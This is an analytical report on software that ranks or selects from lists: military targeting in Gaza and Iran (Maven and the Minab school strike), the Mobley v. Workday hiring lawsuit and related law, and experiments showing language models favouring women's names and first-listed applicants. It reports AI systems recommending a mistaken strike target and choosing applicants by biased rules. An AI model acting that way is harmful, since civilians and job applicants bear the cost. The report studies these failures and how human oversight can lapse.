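A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the cut-off score. Suppose software scores a million adults, 30,000 of whom are fighters. At a cut-off of 90, it lists 60% of the fighters and 0.1% of everyone else. Lowering the cut-off to 80 raises those shares to 80% and 0.5%, and lowering it to 70 raises them to 90% and 2%.

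| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Others listed | Share of the list that is wrong | Share of newly added names that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 970 | 5% | – |
| 80 | 24,000 | 4,850 | 17% | 39% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 19,400 | 42% | 83% |

Moving the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds 17,550 people, of whom 14,550 are not fighters and only 17% are. The error rate for the whole list is much lower because people with high scores are more often fighters. An officer who hears that a list is "83% accurate" and asks for a few thousand more names might reasonably expect about 83% of the additions to be fighters too.

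Abraham's sources said that the cut-off changed. When commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to propose police officers and civil-defence workers. One source said that staff attacked people with lower scores on days with too few targets. A random sample taken in the second week of the war would reveal little about the accuracy of names added later under a lower cut-off.

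The reviewer's 20 seconds could not make up for this. Checking that the target is a man catches a woman the software listed by mistake, but not a male ambulance driver who shares a name with a militant. The people with the lowest scores on the list are the most likely to be there by mistake and need the longest review, but a uniform check gives them the same time as everyone else.

The limit on civilian deaths worked similarly, because one number, set in advance, applied to thousands of homes. Lieblich and Benvenisti object to autonomous weapons because, they argue, nobody considers the person about to be struck. If the officers' account is right, this objection also applies to a process in which a person approved every strike.

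### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 per day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of a 2017 project to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts.

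Officials have described Maven in general terms. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that it combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it finds the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the munitions and the direction of attack. KTVZ, a local broadcaster, reported that Stanley demonstrated the software detecting potential targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI does in seconds work that had taken hours or days. But according to Newswav, he also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

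Journalists and analysts have added details to these officials' accounts. Klare writes that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system can suggest targets and rank ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions.

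The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. The two accounts may describe the same process, since a point of interest becomes a target once someone approves it.

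People, rather than the software, first identified most fixed targets. Former military leaders told Albergotti that US Central Command, which Cooper leads, keeps a list of sites in Iran that people have compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing the Washington Post, says that staff added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

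Maven therefore had at least two jobs. It could find moving or unknown candidate targets that no person had noticed, and it selected and ordered known sites from records that people had written. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that put Maven's overall accuracy at recognising objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old and measure recognition, so they are weak evidence of how well Maven used existing records, which mattered more in Minab.

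### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified by name at least 157 people who died there, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, then reduced the figure to 156 in April after forensic work. The United States has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but as of June it had not officially admitted harming civilians.

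The school building had once been part of the base. In 2019, a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, which still described an Iranian naval facility. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

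The information was also publicly available. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had run a website for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

Some checks that might have caught the error were missing. Under US doctrine, "target vetting", which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone requested it. In 2025 the Trump administration had ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that current and former officials said the programme's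 policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm.

Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the software's warning was correct, but staff were in too much of a hurry to act on it.

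A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had deliberately targeted the school building without adequately verifying what it was. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. It called the failure to verify "beyond mere negligence" and, concluding that the US had acted recklessly, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding concerns the duty to verify a target before attacking it, which applies whether a person or a program proposed the target.

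### Did AI have a part in it?

Early reports mostly suggested that AI had not caused the error. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had built the list. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared the images or found the school with an internet search.

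In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

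The two accounts are compatible. Analysts left a false entry in the database, Maven recommended the site using that entry, and people approved the recommendation. How much difference the recommendation made remains uncertain. Planners working by hand from the same database might also have chosen the site, or they might have placed it further down the list and had more time to look at it. The Pentagon's investigation could help answer this. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to an official who spoke to CNN, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

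On the present evidence, people lost control first when nobody updated the list and again when nobody checked the entry against anything outside the list. This partly supports Roff, because the entry mattered more than the approval. Once the database described a primary school as a naval facility, an officer relying on that database would probably approve the target. But people mostly made the list, so keeping machines out of list-making would not have saved the school.

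The information available to the approving officer also matters. Suppose 260 of 13,000 entries (2%) are out of date. Reviewers who compare each entry with recent images and public maps, and catch nine errors in ten, miss 26. Reviewers who read the same record that the software used may miss all 260, even if they spend an hour on each. Longer review would have helped in Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right about the 20 seconds, but a longer look at the same seven-year-old images would probably have changed nothing in Minab.

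### The order of an approved list

A commander may approve far more targets than the available aircraft and missiles can hit in a day. At Epic Fury's average rate, a force working down a ranked list of 13,000 targets would strike the 300th on the first day and the 12,000th in the sixth week. If a ceasefire came after 20 days, about 6,200 approved targets would survive, and the ranking would have determined which ones.

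Suppose a commander has approved four targets but has only two missiles. Staff have scored each target for military value, and the software can subtract points from that score for each expected civilian death.

| Approved target | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score if deaths count for nothing | Score if each death costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command post in a city | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
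| Missile depot | 9 | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Naval base | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Remote radar | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the ranking ignores civilian deaths, the missiles go to the command post and the depot, with 22 expected deaths. If it subtracts a penalty of 0.2 points for each expected death, they go to the depot and the naval base, with two expected deaths. The force gives up two of its 19 points of military value and avoids 20 expected deaths. Any penalty between 0.1 and 1 point per death leads to the same choice. Whoever sets the penalty has a great deal of power over civilians in the city, even though the commander approved the list and the law may permit every target on it.

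Klare and Albergotti mention strategic importance, fuel and munitions among the factors Maven can use to rank targets, but neither mentions civilian harm. Staff may assess this harm at another stage, as NATO's cycle requires, but an assessment that only removes unlawful targets does not change the order of those that remain.

Analysts tend to keep records current where they expect to need them, so a sudden change of strategy may also move neglected entries to the top of the list. The New York Times reported that Trump had made Iran's navy a leading target of the war, although the navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had focused more on Iran's missiles. The database listed the school in Minab as a naval site, so this could have happened there, though no published finding establishes it. It would fit Roff's view that target lists express strategy, which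 in this case was set by people.

Targets at the top of a list also get the least time for review. Before a site is attacked in the third week, staff may have new images or have learned from mistakes made in the first. In Minab the order probably made a difference, even though the entry was false throughout. When the war began, the school announced that it was closing, and according to many parents the missiles arrived within about half an hour, before families could collect their children. A strike a day later would have been just as badly verified, but most of the children would probably have been at home.

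### Speed, consistency and human approval

Commanders have good reasons to want faster targeting. A mobile launcher may drive away while staff discuss it, and a missile that survives may kill people on the commanders' own side. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI gave an advantage in "targeting cycles", among other things. Joseph Votel, a retired general and former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can examine huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

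An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) extends the argument beyond decision support to autonomous weapons. It discusses a bill that exempts missile defence, where a person often has no time to approve each shot. The article argues that once lawmakers accept this exception, they have to ask which other missions can lawfully run on limits that a commander sets in advance. This is a fair point about incoming missiles, but it is weaker for a fixed target such as a building, because the attacker can usually choose when to strike.

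One argument for using software is that it applies the same test to every target and doesn't get tired or angry. One of Abraham's sources said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But consistency also spreads mistakes. A vengeful analyst may wrongly list several people, whereas software trained on data that counts civil-defence workers as fighters can wrongly list hundreds of them. A consistent error is easier to find and correct if somebody tests for it and has the authority to stop the strikes in the meantime.

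On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). That day, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others, at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a House body, holds hearings on human rights but does not write legislation.

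The reports from Gaza and Iran support what the witnesses said. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. That distinction is useful when approving officers can reject a target and have some independent basis for doing so. An officer who has only a name and 20 seconds has little basis for refusing, so software that officially only supports the decision may control most of it. The tendency to defer extends beyond soldiers, since experiments have found that people choosing between job applicants also follow biased advice from AI.

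Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI, this time to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts also want software to compare every entry with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A program that questions targets can be useful even if it is much less accurate than one that proposes them, because wrongly querying a real naval base wastes an hour of staff time or delays the strike by a day, while wrongly proposing a school may kill people. However, the alerts that staff ignored before Minab suggest that such checks need to be able to stop a strike until someone answers them.

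Britain is also speeding up its targeting. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. In the government's example, a ship or satellite detects a threat and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation disables it. Ministers argue that the web will let commanders decide and act faster. Ministry of Defence policy requires people to remain involved in any use of AI in weapons, to a degree that suits the context. Neither this policy nor the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets a minimum time or amount of information for the person who approves a target.

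Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans. It also criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, officials using any system that scores or ranks targets could not work out how often its proposed targets were wrong, and would have little evidence for setting a cut-off or deciding how long a reviewer needs.

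## Workday and the legal status of automated applicant screening

Recruiters, like the officers who approve targets, often choose from a list that software has already ranked. The outcome of *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, depends on whether the company that makes such software shares responsibility when applicants never get an interview.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers. His main surviving claim is disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful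 because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

### What employers control and what they cannot inspect

An employer writes the job posting and decides what applicants must submit, and the candidate list is whoever applies. In a March 2025 brief, Workday stressed that its customers control much else. They can switch each feature on or off, add another company's tests, and read applications in any order or not at all. They can also write their own rejection rules. For example, a customer can have the software reject everyone unwilling to relocate and email them immediately.

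Customers can switch on a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and each application. It rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or unavailable. Employers can ignore these ratings. But according to the plaintiffs, employers cannot inspect the rules that produce them, so an employer may not know why one accountant is rated "good" and another "fair".

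Workday compares its product to Microsoft Word because every customer buys the same off-the-shelf software. The comparison helps Workday less than it might seem, because if every customer gets the same matching method, that method is Workday's own, even if each customer is free to decide what to do with the grades.

Applicants know even less than employers. They usually can't tell whether an employer switched a feature on, let alone what grade they got. Their lawyers have had limited success finding out how the software treats different groups. This is because a May 2026 discovery order protected Workday's bias-testing data as privileged, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The court did order Workday to hand over some of the demographic reports it had filed with the government.

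### The ruling of July 2024

US laws against employment discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin relied on those words to let Mobley's case against Workday go ahead. She held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function that is traditionally theirs, such as rejecting applicants. As Mobley described it, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria by rote.

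Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the employer chose the rule and the program only carried it out. An email provider is also not an agent when an employer uses its service to send rejections. This distinction is close to the one between selectors with and without discretion.

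At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that builds its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Employers could then escape the law by handing their hiring to someone else's software.

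Workday won on other points. Lin found that the company was not an employment agency, since it did not find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts that showed intent. She was deciding only whether his account was plausible, so she had to assume it was true, and she did not find that the software had rejected him or anyone else.

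Lin took the rejections sent in the middle of the night as a sign that software had made the decision. That inference looks weaker now, because Workday says a customer's own rule, such as the one about relocation, can also trigger an email at 1:50 a.m. without any AI. The timing suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show who wrote the rule that rejected it. If Unum wrote the rule, the software was acting like the spreadsheet in Lin's example.

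### The collective and the 1.1 billion applications

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age discrimination claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations".

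Under Lin's definition, a member must be someone whose application Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. Either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. The definition excludes anyone the software screened only by criteria the employer had chosen. It doesn't fully settle which results count as a recommendation. A "low" grade could count as a denial, but Lin told the two sides to work out whether "good" does too.

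Workday objected that employers use its features in different ways. Lin replied that the harm was having to compete on an unequal footing, so at this early stage it didn't matter how much weight each employer gave to the software's results. In July 2025 she brought two more features into the case, Spotlight and Fetch, from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired.

Workday said in a declaration that its customers had received more than 1.1 billion applications through Workday Recruiting between 2020 and 2024. Reports of the case often repeat this number, which Workday gave to argue that the collective would be unmanageably large. The figure counts applications rather than people, and one plaintiff alone had sent thousands. It also includes applications from people of every age, successful applications, and applications to employers that never switched on an AI feature.

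Workday's brief also gives 1.1 billion as the number of *rejected* applications, extrapolated from the plaintiffs' estimate that customers received 266 million applications and made 24 million job offers in 2023. Neither version is a count of rejections by AI. Judge Lin called the number a "rough estimate" that ignored the limits in her definition of the collective. A little over 15,000 people have joined the collective so far.

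### The case in 2026

In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims about age, as HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A later appeal on this point could still end the age claim.

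Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with California employment law. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that any particular employer broke the law. The claims can also cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state.

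Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. But she dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday was anyone's agent.

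### Did the customers decide?

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, and that every application stays available for them to read.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job, and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the software ranks highest. The recruiter interviews a few of those applicants, hires one and rejects the other 19, but the software's ranking has already determined the outcome for the remaining 480. The recruiter could have read those applications too, but at two minutes each that would have taken 16 hours, and employers buy screening software largely to avoid such work. Workday advertised on its website that it could shorten hiring by automatically "dispositioning"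 candidates or moving them forward.

So the defence fails when a recruiter works this way. But not all of Workday's customers do, and some applications go unread even though the software didn't reject them.

| How the recruiter handles 500 applications | Rejected unread | Whose rule rejected them |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the 20 that the software ranks highest | 480 | The software maker's, applied to the employer's posting |
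| Rejects the 300 who won't relocate and reads the rest | 300 | The employer's |
| Reads only the 20 whom current staff recommended | 480 | The employer's |
| Reads all 500, with the software's grades on the screen | 0 | None, though the grades may sway the recruiter |

Workday's brief describes customers who review only personal recommendations, so the third row is not fanciful. The number of unread applications is the same in the first and third rows, but only in the first has the employer given up the choice. (Hiring through friends of current staff may well be discriminatory too, but that is the employer's doing.)

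The evidence in the November filings is limited for both sides. Workday says that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features, while nearly 500 had not, and that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both groups.

The declarations don't come from a random sample of applicants, which weakens that comparison. People join a lawsuit like this because employers have rejected them, so they were bound to report rejections from both groups. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants passed screening at each kind of employer. According to Workday, the discovery data doesn't include ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or offer an opinion on what caused the rejections. This is a serious gap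 in the plaintiffs' case, and it also means that nobody has shown the software to be harmless.

### Keeping control while handing over judgement

An agent, in the ordinary legal sense, acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. According to the complaint, employers cannot inspect how the software decides, which makes it unclear how they could control it. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the law solved this problem long before software existed.

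The argument relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. Under the *Restatement*, agency depends on whether the principal agreed to the arrangement, whether the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to its control, and whether the agent agreed or did the work. Only control is in doubt here. The principal needs only the *right* to control the agent, even if it never uses that right. A person can be an agent even if the principal may not direct their professional judgement. For example, a client can dismiss a lawyer but cannot dictate the lawyer's view of the law.

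An employer that uses Workday likewise keeps the right to end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule any of them, but it hands over the judgement about each applicant. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion" and finds the same idea, without the name, in Lin's 2024 ruling.

Two recent changes could also weaken the agent theory. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to government agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, and in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang replies that the theory never depended on that guidance. Congress left "agent" undefined, and courts give an undefined legal term its common-law meaning.

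Chang then uses "decisional weight" to separate agents from mere suppliers. A vendor that supplies a searchable database of candidates exercises none, while one whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications exercises plenty. If the software only recommends, the answer depends on what recruiters do with the recommendations. Chang would treat a recommendation as a rejection if recruiters are free to disagree but almost never do. Chang suggests that plaintiffs could look for signs such as a vendor's promise to cut recruiters' screening time, or figures showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

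Chang rejects the usual objection that such liability would cripple the software industry, arguing that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades and are still in business, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. This seems right, at least for a company with more than 11,500 customers. A small vendor might struggle to insure itself against the practices of recruiters it doesn't know.

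The argument about control is less convincing. Anyone who uses a spreadsheet can also stop using it, change its settings, check its results and overrule them. If those rights amount to control over an agent, they can't explain why Workday might be an agent and the spreadsheet's maker isn't, so the distinction has to depend entirely on decisional weight.

Employers differ in how much weight they give the software's recommendations. Workday could be the agent of a company whose recruiters read only the top 20 applicants, but merely a supplier to another company using the same software. Chang accepts that recommendations raise questions of fact, but this also gives Workday its best argument in November, that a court could judge agency only job by job. Judge Lin was able to set the issue aside in 2025 because preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations. In March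 she will have to examine the evidence more closely.

Chang sometimes treats allegations as settled, for instance writing that Workday rejects applicants before anyone has looked at their files, which Workday denies. Chang also finds strong support in the agreement of "three independent drafters", but one of the three is the plaintiffs' legal team. The most useful of the three is California's Civil Rights Council. Under its October 2025 regulations, anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf is an agent, even if an automated system does some or all of the work.

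In January 2026, applicants avoided the question of who decided by suing another screening company, Eightfold AI, under consumer reporting laws, including the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The act gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them, including a right to dispute mistakes. Chang thinks the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations, which puts it lower on the scale of weight.

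A vendor's liability does not relieve the employer of its own. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut made this explicit in a law that took effect on 1 October 2026 and bars employers from citing AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

The EU Court of Justice considered a very similar defence in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

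Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. On a narrower reading, the article would not have applied, because a bank employee had formally refused the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

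The judges, like Lin, were worried about a gap that would have left OQ with no one to ask for an explanation. The bank made the final decision but could not explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but said it had decided nothing.

The case concerned credit, but Article 22 also covers recruitment, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. If the 500 applicants were in Germany, the 480 whose applications nobody read could plausibly argue that the ranking was a decision about them. The top 20 would have a weaker argument, because a person considered each of them and the software's ranking served only as information for that person.

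Where Article 22 applies, an automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand that a human review the case and can contest the result. But the court didn't specify how strongly a recruiter has to draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. Relying on it "almost every time" is enough, and the court didn't need to decide whether relying on it half the time would be.

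### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

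An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not detect the age discrimination that Mobley alleges.

The definition is easy to get around. The law applies if a score counts for 40% of a decision and two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the others to 35% each. The score may still settle who gets the job if every applicant's experience and references earn nearly the same marks, because almost all the difference between applicants then comes from the software.

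Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Many of the rest may have been breaking the law, or may have decided it didn't apply to them, and an outsider cannot tell which.

The audit is also weak where recruiters read only the top of a ranking, because it compares groups at the median when a tool gives scores. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the highest share of any group. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

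Suppose the 500 applicants are 250 men and 250 women who are equally good, and the software marks women down by a quarter of a standard deviation on average. (Experiments with language models have measured biases of this general kind.) The results below assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Applicants who count as selected | Men | Women | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
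| The top 250, as in the audit | 137 | 113 | 0.82 |
| The top 20, whom the recruiter reads | 13 | 7 | 0.58 |

The tool would score above the 0.8 threshold in its audit, even though a woman is little more than half as likely as a man to have her application read. A small difference in average scores produces a large disparity among the top-ranked applicants, so the harm depends heavily on how few applications the recruiter reads. The vendor doesn't control that number, and the employer may not know it matters.

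Fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, as Mills notes, but a state audit in December 2025 found that enforcement was weak. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A system can be exempt if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it only converts CVs to a common format. That exemption never applies to profiling, which includes automatically assessing how well a person is likely to perform at work. A vendor whose software grades applicants therefore couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that recruiters give the grades little weight.

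The Act would require vendors to test their systems, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers would have to assign that oversight to trained staff with the authority to disregard the output. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Employers would also have to tell applicants that they were using the system, and an applicant significantly harmed by a decision could ask the employer to explain the system's part in it.

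None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those for hiring systems now begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, European applicants rely mainly on the GDPR, SCHUFA and ordinary discrimination law.

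### The weight of the selection

The test under all four bodies of law is how much the software's selection contributed to the outcome, regardless of who formally makes the decision.

| Law | When the selection carries enough weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US discrimination law, as Lin has applied it so far | The software takes part in deciding whom to reject | The vendor may be liable as well as the employer |
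| GDPR, after SCHUFA | The recipient draws strongly on the score | Limits on use, and often a right to human review |
| Local Law 144 | The output is the only or the heaviest criterion, or overrules people | A yearly audit and a notice |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system materially influences the outcome; profiling always qualifies | Testing, documentation and trained oversight |

A grading tool qualifies under the AI Act because of what it is built to do. Whether it qualifies under the other three laws depends at least partly on how recruiters use it, which is harder to prove but closer to what matters to an applicant.

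A court has to ask both how far the selection determined the outcome and who wrote the selection rule. An employer's rule against people who won't relocate fully determines the outcome for those it excludes, but it is still the employer's decision. Lin dealt with such rules by leaving purely employer-chosen criteria out of the collective.

How often recruiters overrule the software doesn't show how much its ranking influences them. A recruiter who agrees with 98% of its recommendations may be approving them blindly, or may have read every application and found the software to be right. An employer could learn more by shuffling the order of applicants for a sample of vacancies. If recruiters still chose the same people, the ranking would have little influence. If they interviewed whoever was at the top, the ranking would have been determining most of their choices.

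Nobody appears to have run such a test in *Mobley*. Workday has told the court that it can see which customers turned on its AI features and, with those customers' consent, what grade an applicant received. Those records could show whom the software scored, but to show that the scores mattered, the plaintiffs would also need to know which applications the recruiters opened.

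## Experiments in which language models choose from a fixed list of applicants

The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* differ in age, experience and many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed to their rejections. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the list themselves. They give a language model a job description and two or more equally good CVs, and ask it to pick the best applicant. Because the CVs are equally good, the instruction doesn't determine the choice. If the model keeps choosing women, or whoever is listed first, the pattern must come from its own selection rule.

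No two CVs are exactly equal, so researchers often show the model the same pair again with the names exchanged. If the model picks the same CV both times, whether it carries Anna's name or Ben's, it chose based on the CV, but if it picks Anna both times, it probably chose based on her name.

### Women's names and first places

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Each of the 22 models chose once for every job description, then again with the names swapped. About 0.4% of the 30,800 requests produced no usable answer.

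The models saw each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped the second time, and chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. When their results were combined, the preference was also significant for every profession except carpenter. A model that ignored names would pick the same CV both times, and so choose the woman once and the man once. The models must therefore have picked the woman both times in at least 13.8% of pairs (twice the excess over 50%), which means that swapping the names changed which CV won in at least that share, or about one pair in seven.

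Adding a line that stated each applicant's sex raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. When he gave each label equally often to men and women, the models chose men and women equally often, which confirms that the preference came from the names rather than the rest of the CVs.

The preference for women almost disappeared when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women still scored higher on average, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When a model must choose between equally qualified candidates, a preference that barely changes their scores can still decide the choice. An employer that tested its software by scoring CVs one at a time might conclude that it was neutral, and then use it to choose between finalists.

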